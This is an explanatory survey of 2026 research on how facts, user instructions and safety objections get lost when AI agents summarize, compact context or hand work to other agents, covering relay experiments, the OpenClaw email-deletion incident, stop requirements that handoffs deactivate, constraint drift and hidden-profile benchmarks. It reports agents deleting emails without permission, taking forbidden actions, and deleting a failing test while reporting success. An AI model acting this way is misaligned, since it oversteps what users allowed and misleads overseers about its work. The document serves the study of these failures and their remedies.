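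Sol's relay lost more marks in worlds that took Sol longer to solve. In the 13 worlds that Sol solved within two lives with its full memory, the relay lost 0.03 marks. In the 23 worlds that took Sol more than four lives, or that it never solved, the relay lost 1.01. Weaker models lost little in the worlds that were hardest for them, because they had learned almost nothing to pass on. A better model may therefore have the same trouble with harder problems.

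Chains of people seem to do better. In the earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues that Liu's was modeled on, chains of eight players did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But many of Liu's worlds take more than one life to work out, and nobody has tested people on them.

### Summaries of summaries

The loss splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

Here $M$, $F$, $C$ and $R$ are the scores for Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay. The first difference is the cost of changing the agent, the second is the cost of compressing the record once, and the third is the cost of writing each note from the previous note. Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost most:

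| Model | Total loss (marks) | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, and Astra's fresh agents did slightly better than the agent that had played every life. For Sol and Astra, the two stronger models, most of the loss came from repeated compression. When the writer could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra, but only 40% for Terra.

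The 70% and 82% are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked these worlds because the relay had done badly in them, and some of those results will have been bad luck, so new runs would tend to score better even without the record. Sol's results avoid this problem because they cover all 56 worlds. In those results, the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%.

Liu also had a model check which rules each note contained. If one of Sol's relay notes had a rule right, the next note had it right 89% of the time, a half-life of about six hops. If a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The earlier formula for dropped and invented flags also works here, with $a = 0.11$ for losing a rule and $b = 0.14$ for finding one. The share of rules in the notes should settle near

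$$\frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{0.14}{0.25} = 56\%$$

Sol's notes contained 30% of the rules after the first life. From that starting point, the formula predicts 48% after the fifth life. The actual figure was 50%, and it stayed there. The prediction is rough because it ignores the few rules that the notes got wrong. The agents were fairly good at keeping what they knew, but they added little, since each one could add only what a single life had taught it.

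Different instructions to the writer barely helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request for a note, 1.98 with a request to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 with a request for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Notes written with a request to mark what was verified and record unexplained observations scored 3.49, against 3.83 for ordinary notes of the same length. Liu reports that last comparison only for notes of 1,500 characters, which already did about as well as short notes written from the record. The request might work better for short notes, which have more room to improve.

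Lengthening the summaries from 300 to 1,500 characters raised Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the writer had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Lengthening them to 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

### Suspicions that nobody can state yet

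This matters for concerns too, although that is an inference because Liu's agents had no objections to pass on. The closest thing they had was rules about dangers. In the worlds that were hard for Sol to hand over, its notes left out those rules about as often as other rules.

The reviewer in the missing-approval case could see the whole problem at once. Suppose instead that the file contains a forged approval. The first agent notices that the approver was on leave that week, the second that the approval has no ticket number, and the third that it came from an unfamiliar address. Each detail has an innocent explanation, so only an agent that knows all three is likely to suspect a forgery.

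Let $q$ be the chance that a writer keeps a detail whose importance it doesn't understand. The first detail has to survive two rewrites and the second has to survive one, so the third agent has all three with probability $q^3$. For $k$ details, found by $k$ agents in a row, the probability is

$$q^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

If each detail survives with probability $q = 0.9$, three details all survive 73% of the time and ten details 35% of the time. With $q = 0.5$, the figures are 13% and 0.1%. These figures assume that writers drop details independently. Nobody has measured $q$ for this kind of detail, but it is probably low, because a writer with limited space has no reason to mention that someone was on leave.

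A suspicion lost like this is very hard to detect afterwards because there was never a warning for any agent to ignore or withhold. A test that counts how many stated concerns reach the end of a chain would miss it, but an agent that reads all the original records might notice.

### Taking over half-finished code

Liu used artificial games, whereas KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, used 75 real programming tasks. They interrupted a coding agent at up to three points per task and had another agent take over. These points were after the first edit to the code, after the first test result, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. This gave 181 handoffs. The successor always got the original task and the half-finished code. In one condition it got nothing else, and in the other three it also got either the first agent's full log, a free-form summary or structured notes.

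The cells show the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (the successor's actions and the tool results they produced):

| What came with the code | Qwen successor | Gemma successor | Devstral successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
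| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Giving the successor any account of the earlier work, rather than the code alone, cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the tokens it had to read by 42% to 63%. The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The full log helped all three successors, but with either kind of notes only Devstral's improvement was statistically clear. The first prompt was about nine times as long with the full log as with notes, yet total reading still fell by at least half compared with the code alone, because the successor had less to rediscover.

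Successors without any account of the earlier work needed the most steps after a failed test. The files don't show what the first agent tried or why it changed course, so the successor has to find out again. The files also leave out concerns, such as a user's request to ask first, and the successor can't recover those by rerunning a test. These results cover only one handoff, and in 61 of the 181 cases the code already passed the official tests, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it.

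### An instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the same setup had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

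This explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. She had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and two of the 25 where it had kept it (8%). The sessions used only 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, so the 25 sessions that kept the instruction may come from as few as five different summaries.

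Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the rest of the summary was still there. In one example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 different instructions, such as showing a draft before sending an email, in histories of around 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini's retention rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of history. Summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90%. Calling an instruction important helped, but with the best open setup it only raised retention from 24% to 38%.

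Keeping lasting instructions in a separate list worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages, copied any such instructions into the list, and attached it to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

### Why some summaries keep 81% and others 17%

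*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports far less loss in real use. The researchers listed 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction in 44 Claude Code sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them.

The tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models. They also built some histories by stitching together more than a hundred separate chats, so an instruction from the first message could easily look out of date. Stitching can't fully explain the gap, though, because summaries of unstitched coding runs kept at most 28.6% of the instructions that were already in the task.

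The 81% average also combines very different loss rates, and the difference matters for concerns. The summaries lost only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A rule that security must approve a document before anyone sends it belongs with the last two. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation.

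Salle and colleagues also tracked three rules through long programming runs with many compactions. The rules were to write original code, not to copy the reference program and not to use the internet. The last column shows how much would be left if every summary kept the same share as the first.

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share left | Share left at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
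| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | Under 0.1% |

This table is the closest thing to a survival curve for working agents, but it combines results from different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 rules, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 0.51. At the lowest compaction threshold, Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about five. The later rows therefore come mainly from models whose summaries omit more rules, and the curve would fall somewhat even if no single run got worse after its first summary.

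Instructing the model in the summarizing prompt to include constraints that should persist wasn't enough to preserve them. Each summary also replaced the original task prompt. Keeping that prompt in context permanently, as some agents do, would protect rules stated at the start but not ones the user added later.

A developer who looks only at task scores could easily miss these losses. For Opus and GPT-5.4, scores showed no relationship with the number of compactions. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so forgetting can't explain why they started.

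### Entries with no source

Summaries also add unsupported information. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked summaries written with OpenClaw's compaction prompt and found that up to 67.7% of the open to-do items had no source in the tool results or the previous summary. They traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the agent made its mistake by following a specific line of the summary. In 15 runs, that line had changed the meaning of the user's task. One user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request", but the summary described the task as sending the list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

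To address this, Min and Chen delete summary entries that have no such source. This raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three of its attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. However, the filter could also delete an agent's concerns, because it removes entries that contain only the agent's own interpretation. For example, it would keep "The approver was on leave" but might delete "this approval may be forged". Min and Chen measured whether tasks succeeded, so it is unknown how often the filter would delete such concerns.

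## What handoffs do to an objection that should stop the work

Most of the experiments so far tracked facts, but a fact can be passed on without affecting what the next agent does. Sun and colleagues tested the missing-approval case and others like it. In each of 1,296 simulated episodes, a reviewing agent correctly identified an unmet condition, a model wrote a handoff, and an executor (the agent that acts) chose what to do without seeing the original policy. The executor chose a forbidden action 60.8% of the time when the handoff left the approval for someone else to resolve, and never when the handoff contained the complete requirement.

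### A requirement with four parts

The tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data, changing an audit log or sharing a document outside the company. Each came with a fixed list of possible actions, some of them forbidden until somebody resolved the unmet condition. A complete stop requirement has four parts:

| Part | In the missing-approval case |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the summary |
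| Missing condition | Security approval for sharing it externally |
| Responsible authority | The security team |
| Safe fallback | Request approval |

Sun and colleagues say a requirement has "semantic availability" if the next agent can still read it, and "operational preservation" if it still restricts that agent.

A handoff counted as preserving the requirement only if it presented the requirement as an active block, kept the missing condition and the fallback, and didn't turn the requirement into a caveat or something to check later. All but two of the other handoffs counted as deactivated. The scoring is weakened by relying partly on labels from the model that wrote the handoff, but five other models judged 240 handoffs without seeing the scores, and their majority agreed with the overall verdict in 93% of the clear cases.

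The executor had instructions to take the safe fallback if the handoff contained an explicit block, and not to stop for mere caveats. If the handoff described approval as a formality, an executor that sent the document was therefore following its instructions. A more suspicious executor would probably have taken fewer forbidden actions after the same handoffs.

### Five ways to weaken it

The precedent example in this table is invented, and the others follow cases in the paper.

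| Handoff | Example | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership deferral: leaves the approval to a later agent | An old memory note looks like permission, and nobody in particular has to check it | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression: shortens the record over several simulated stages | Approval for one ticket seems to cover a copy of it, because the summary omits that approvals don't transfer | 97.2% | 31.9% |
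| Repeated low-risk framing: repeats that the risk is low | An expired exception for a different case becomes a reason to go ahead | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: puts a plan or deadline before the requirement | Redacting the summary counts as enough preparation for sending it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution: uses a similar case in place of current approval | "Security approved last month's summary" | 38.3% | 24.2% |

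Sun and colleagues tested three other conditions, built around a deadline, a summary of responsibilities and a consensus. Handoffs written under each one deactivated about 35% of requirements and led to forbidden actions in 25% to 31% of episodes. The study's rates don't show how often agents write such handoffs by themselves, because the researchers designed each condition to push the writer in a particular direction.

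The 336 control handoffs lost nothing, which was close to guaranteed because they carried a ready-made statement of the requirement. They also led to no forbidden actions. This result is more informative because it shows that the executors obeyed a complete requirement every time they received one.

The scores for the separate parts help show whether a deactivated requirement was omitted or softened. With repeated low-risk framing, 76.4% of handoffs were deactivated, but only 37.5% omitted or weakened the missing condition. At least half of the deactivated handoffs must therefore have mentioned the condition properly. Under multihop compression, 73.6% of handoffs omitted or weakened it, so much of the damage there may have been ordinary loss of information.

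Ownership deferral led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions as multihop compression, even though it deactivated fewer requirements. Deactivation is thus a poor guide to what the executor will do. Loss of the safe fallback is a much better one:

| Handoffs | Deactivated | Fallback lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop compression | 97.2% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | 76.4% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
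| Plan assimilation | 65.3% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| "Restart state" condition | 50.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Five conditions written in one step | 43.7% | 36.7% | 33.8% |
| Compression that keeps fixed fields | 27.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

The five one-step conditions include ownership deferral and precedent substitution. Executors that still had information about alternative actions rarely took the forbidden one, even when the rest of the requirement was badly degraded. Six groups are too few to establish that this information made the difference, but the repair experiments also suggest it did.

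### More compression, but not a survival curve

Sun and colleagues also compared increasingly severe forms of summarizing, with 48 episodes for each. The third column shows the average share of five elements that remained in the handoff. Four are the parts of the requirement, except that the source of the finding replaces the responsible authority. The fifth is the forbidden action.

| Handoff | Simulated hops | Elements kept | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
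|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light summary | 1 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Normal handoff | 2 | 35.0% | 100.0% | 54.2% |
| Compressed | 3 | 24.2% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Aggressive | 4 | 25.0% | 100.0% | 79.2% |

A single model response contained all the simulated stages and the final handoff, so this table doesn't show whether an objection survives being passed through four agents. The three-hop and four-hop handoffs were also worded to suggest that everyone had agreed to deliver, so they added pressure to proceed as well as compressing the message.

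Requirements weren't lost at a steady rate. If each hop had preserved 75% of them, as the light summary did, 56% would have survived two hops and 32% would have survived four. In the experiment, none survived two hops or four. The drop is this steep partly because each handoff was scored as a pass or a fail, while the elements themselves disappeared more gradually.

A quarter of the light summary's handoffs were already damaged, but developers who tested only the executor's actions would have seen a perfect score.

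### Repairing the message or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues then added parts of the requirement back to damaged handoffs, using 64 episodes for each repair.

| Part added back | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Missing condition | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority | 21.9% |
| Safe fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0.0% |
| All four | 0.0% |

This is the clearest evidence that mentioning a problem differs from letting it stop the work. Stating that approval was missing hardly helped, but adding the stop status eliminated the forbidden actions. The executor's instruction to ignore caveats surely contributed. Besides changing a sentence, the repairs updated the handoff's status labels and, where they added a fallback, its recommended action.

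In another test, the researchers kept 64 damaged handoffs fixed and ran each through two executor setups. Restoring all four parts raised the share of executors that recognized the block from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut the share that took a forbidden action from 85.2% to 0.0%. When the researchers restored everything except the stop status, 40.6% recognized the block and 7.0% took a forbidden action, even though the handoff still named the forbidden action.

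Telling the executor to check for visible authorization worked almost as well, cutting the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter checks eliminated them. But the handoffs were unchanged, and 95.3% of them still counted as deactivated. A second agent that later used the same record without that instruction would have the original problem.

Ideally, a developer would use both a check before acting, which protects against mistakes the reviewer never caught, and a complete record, which helps every later reader. The researchers already knew the correct requirement when they made the repair in the experiment, an advantage that a real repair lacks. In practice, the easiest way to keep the requirement correct is to copy the reviewer's four parts into each message unchanged.

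### Large differences between models

Forbidden actions varied widely by model, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without extended reasoning, took part in a third of the 1,296 episodes, but those episodes produced about 80% of the forbidden actions. GPT-5.4-mini's episodes had damaged handoffs in 22.7% of cases but no forbidden actions.

These rates include the controls. Without them, the share of deactivated handoffs ranges from about 22% for the largest Qwen3.5 model to about 95% for DeepSeek without extended reasoning. In a smaller set of 68 episodes that also included controls, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning deactivated 2.9% of requirements. Figures such as 76.7% and 60.8% therefore don't describe any particular system, and developers would have to measure the rates for the model they use.

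### Tests with separate agents

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, used agents that really were separate. The agents handled simulated bank customers under rules on identity checks and money laundering. Either one agent did everything, or three agents worked in sequence, or an orchestrator delegated to subagents. In the hardest cases, a fact that should decide whether to escalate had to cross two handoffs. The cells show how often agents discovered such a fact and then lost it:

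| Model | One agent | Three in sequence | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

For the three-agent sequence, these counts correspond to a per-hop retention of about 0.66 with Qwen and 0.98 with GPT-4.1 mini. The samples are small, and a program judged survival by searching for particular strings, so it may have counted some reworded facts as lost. The agents also failed in many other ways, and only eight of 596 episodes met all the criteria for success.

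The orchestrator's team with Qwen was better at finding problems than the single agent, discovering relevant facts in 27 of 100 episodes compared with 16. But it lost those facts in 22 of the 27 episodes, so fewer reached the agent that had to decide.

Losing a fact could cause a missed escalation or a false alarm. In one task, the deciding agent failed to escalate because the hidden owner of a customer's business had been lost. In another, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person but a different date of birth and nationality. When those details were lost, the agent escalated an innocent customer's case. The earlier formula covered only false alarms that agents invent, but false alarms can also arise when agents drop the evidence against a concern.

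In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared how well handoffs preserved ordinary facts and rules on using them, such as "do not include the appointment in the final note". They scored each item from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). Without a tight length limit, GPT-5-mini's handoffs averaged 0.95 for rules and 0.99 for facts. When each handoff was limited to one sentence of 25 words, rules fell to 0.69 while facts stayed near 1.00. The original exchanges averaged 29 words, so a little shortening was enough to lose a rule. Hedges such as "not confirmed" scored 0.48 under the limit, which is consistent with how quickly they disappeared from the library story.

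How firmly the rules were worded when they reached the next agent mattered, but labeling them as instructions instead of context made no consistent difference. When GPT-5-mini received private information with the advice to "use discretion", it revealed the information in 35 of 48 cases. When it was told explicitly that the information was confidential, it did so in two. A reviewer who politely writes that there "may be a question" about approval therefore risks having the objection ignored, even if every later agent copies the sentence exactly.

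Wang and colleagues also ran real three-hop chains on 12 scenarios. When each agent received the whole previous message, the loss of rules after the first hop was small and could have been due to chance. When agents could recall only part of the message, GPT-5-mini's score for rules fell by 0.38 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 0.28. This suggests that extra hops alone don't explain the near-total loss in Sun and colleagues' multihop conditions, though the two studies' tasks and scoring differ.

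Judging these losses by the final outputs would have been misleading, because later agents sometimes dropped the private information along with the rule that protected it. This reduced the number of leaks even as more rules disappeared.

### Constraint drift

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer a broader account of such failures in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They define constraint drift as the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" while agents work. A constraint has this force if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the authority the agent acts under, can be checked against the action's effects, and can be reconstructed afterwards.

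They distinguish five kinds of drift, which can overlap:

| Kind | Example from a coding task |
|---|---|
| Memory | "Do not delete outside this folder" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority | Permission to read a file becomes permission to edit it |
| Information flow | A secret key ends up in an internal message |
| Accountability | A log records a deletion, but not who authorized it |
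| Pursuit of the task | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

In the missing-approval case, a planner that calls the approval a formality causes memory drift. An orchestrator that takes "prepare the summary" as permission to send it causes authority drift. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a similar pattern in delegated tasks, where the goal survives each handoff but the user's limits weaken.

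Li and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't rely on agents to remember constraints. They propose instead a separate, digitally signed record of the rules in force, which software checks before any critical action. If an agent tried to send the summary, the software would look up the approval requirement and block the action, whatever the planner had written.

One criticism is that many constraints, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague for software to check. Li and colleagues reply that only constraints that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need a checkable form, and that the rest can stay with written policies and human reviewers. This is a reasonable answer for a standing rule about approvals, but it works less well for an objection that a reviewer raises halfway through a task, because someone first has to record it. If the agent recording it considers the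 problem minor, the software will have nothing to enforce.

Another objection is that constant checks would make the system slow or rigid. The paper proposes checking only risky steps, such as deleting files or sharing them externally. Its data illustrate the danger of excessive filtering, since the strictest filter tested stopped every forbidden disclosure but also removed all the information the final answers were allowed to contain.

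Most of this is argument. The measurements come from replaying 4,979 records of agents handling private data:

| Protection | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| Filter on final answers | 2.9% | 68.8% |
| Check on every message | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The table supports the claim that a safe final answer can hide earlier violations, much as the authorization check hid damaged handoffs. It doesn't measure drift, because it doesn't show that agents started with a working constraint and then lost it. The agents in the replay also didn't have to continue their work with the censored messages.

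### Doubts that become settled premises

An agent may also have doubts that it never writes down. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when a shaky decision reaches the next agent as a result that looks reliable.

Suppose an agent choosing between three search queries gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.23 nats in the first case and 1.10 in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. The agent sends the same query both times. The next agent can judge whether the query looks sensible, but it can't tell from the query alone how close the choice was, because the data processing inequality also applies to the first agent's uncertainty.

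When an agent resolves an uncertainty and passes on only its conclusion, the next agent may treat that conclusion as a premise. For example, an agent asked where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born might find two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If it reports only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next agent has no reason to suspect there was a second composer. A reviewer might also be unsure whether an old approval covers a new security summary, decide that it probably does, and write only "approved". These examples show how this can happen, but not how often.

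Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, which answered questions using web search. They sampled 20 answers per question and called the model uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. They then tested how well a predictor could identify the uncertain cases when given different kinds of handoff. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so guessing gives 0.5.

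| What the predictor received | Score | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written note on uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The ranking scores support the idea that a bare answer leaves out much of the writer's doubt and that a written note preserves some of it. The classification figures are less impressive than they look, because about 79% of the questions were uncertain by the paper's stricter definition. If the test used that definition, always answering "uncertain" would do about as well as a predictor with the written note. The table measures whether a trained predictor can detect doubt, not whether the next agent would act on it.

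Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a related remedy. They passed claims through chains of five agents, using models of four to eight billion parameters. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although no agent verified anything.

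In chains that used one model throughout, 62.7% of the final versions kept the original claim's meaning. The average share of unsupported additions in a message rose from 21% after the first agent to 31% after the fifth. When the claim was accompanied by a structured record of its source, evidence and lack of support, about 97% of the final versions kept its meaning, and 2% of the content was unsupported additions.

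It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from telling agents that the claim was unsupported. The agents with the record also had a separate field for the claim, which made it easy to copy, while the others had to write a summary. At each stage, 84% to 94% of outputs reproduced the record correctly. If errors at the five stages were independent, only about 60% of chains would have reproduced it correctly every time.

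## Experiments on information held by only one agent

The relay experiments started from a message that already contained the fact or the warning. In a working team, an agent first has to mention that information, and a model that copies reliably may still fail to mention it. DeepSeek-v4-flash, for example, lost almost nothing in Zeng's chains. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, put the same model in groups where each agent knew something the others didn't. When the agents simply took turns speaking, the groups chose the right answer only 38.4% of the time.

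### Why talking may not help

This kind of test, called a hidden profile, goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), a study of groups of people. In one example from the paper, three people choose between options A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favor A and four favor B.

| Person | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
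| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | 7 facts | 4 facts |

Each person knows four facts for B and three for A, so everyone starts out preferring B. If they pooled what they know, they would choose A.

Discussion might not lead them to A, because three people can mention a shared fact and only one can mention an unshared fact. Suppose each person mentions each fact they know with a probability of 30%. A shared fact then has a probability of $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ of being mentioned, compared with 30% for an unshared fact. On average, the group hears 4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6 facts for B and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 facts for A. B comes out slightly ahead, although seven facts favor A and only four favor B. The group hears more facts for A on average only if people mention more than about 38% of what they know.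 Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that support their current preference, which would further increase the talk about B.

In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When the information was split, each student saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points. The groups tended to choose whoever had the most support before the discussion, even though their members together knew enough to pick the best candidate.

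Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, also found that groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. A long discussion can therefore do little to improve a decision if it keeps returning to what everyone already knew.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four community leaders have to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one more fact:

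- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out West City, and the last two rule out East Town, so the answer is North Hill. Each fact means little on its own, like the details that pointed to a forged approval in the earlier example.

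Three of the tasks are handwritten and five come from studies with people. GPT-4.1 generated another 200, of which 57 passed a test. A task passed if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own.

Across 15 models, groups with split information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below its score with all the facts. Better individual reasoning didn't reliably help, and the GPT-5 models did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Newer models have the same problem. In Babu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 43.1% when agents took turns and 95.4% with all the facts.

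People aren't very good at sharing information that only one group member holds either. On the three handwritten tasks, they scored 38.5% after a group chat and 60.4% when given all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3% in the same two conditions.

A working team would probably do better than 30.1%. Li and colleagues didn't tell the agents that others had different information, whereas an orchestrator's context shows that its subagent has read files the orchestrator hasn't. Their prompt also limited each contribution to one or two sentences.

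### Failing to ask, to tell or to use

To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues changed them in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarizes in each round what agents have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two relevant facts and a reason against the leading option, then sum up and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
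| Every agent's facts all appear in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

With every fact in front of them, agents nearly always chose correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in bringing facts up and not in reasoning about them. That fits GPT-4.1 well, but the secretary's effect on Gemini complicates it. A secretary can only repeat facts that somebody has already mentioned, so the jump to 71.3% suggests that many facts had come up and the agents hadn't used them. (The summaries may also have made it easier to notice what was missing.)

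The scores in the first row are suspiciously low compared with those on the whole benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% in groups of four. Either these 18 tasks were unusually hard or the researchers measured the baseline differently, so the size of the improvements is uncertain. The high scores in the last row don't depend on the baseline, though.

It's harder to say whether agents failed to share information or failed to ask for it, because no test separated the two. On the three handwritten tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents about the uneven information raised their score from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well short of 73.3%. The evidence on asking comes from reading the conversations. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro remarked when a point was new to them and asked for missing facts, while weaker ones agreed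 on an answer before they had shared the facts.

A devil's advocate doesn't reliably help. Having one agent in a group of four dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Babu and colleagues had more success with a program that directs the discussion. On each turn, the program picks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute new evidence. Across 12 models, the average score rose from 26% to 83%. Accuracy dropped most when the researchers removed the option of calling on agents that had said little. But the program also tries out possible next messages before committing to one, which may account for part of the gain. The scores with the program also evidently don't cover all 65 tasks, since they are all multiples of 1/45.

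### Was the fact missing or just unused?

Chu and Shen can tell whether the message or the reader caused an individual mistake. For each case, they have a list of facts that are enough to work out the answer. They check which of those facts reached the final reader, and they also test the same model with all the facts. If a fact was missing and the model succeeds when it has everything, the message probably caused the mistake. If every fact arrived and the reader still got the answer wrong, the reader caused it, as in the earlier lookup test with 1,024 entries.

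| Task | Wrong answers | What the reader lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product fit an order? (Qwen3.5-9B) | 10 of 60 | A listed fact in all 10 cases |
| The same task (Qwen3.5-27B) | 7 of 60 | A listed fact in all 7 cases |
| Look up one entry, agents taking turns (Qwen3.5-9B) | 18 of 600 | The request itself in all 18 cases |

In the first two rows, the instructions caused much of the trouble. The first agent to speak had three relevant facts and just enough room for them, but a planning guide advised it to send at most two.

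The number of wrong answers also greatly understates how much information was missing. With the larger model, the order's temperature requirement was absent from 40 of the 60 discussions, but only seven ended in a wrong answer. Often the other facts are enough to determine the answer, since a product with the wrong connector doesn't fit whatever its temperature rating. A team could likewise omit security concerns for months without harm if the documents it sent happened to be safe to share.

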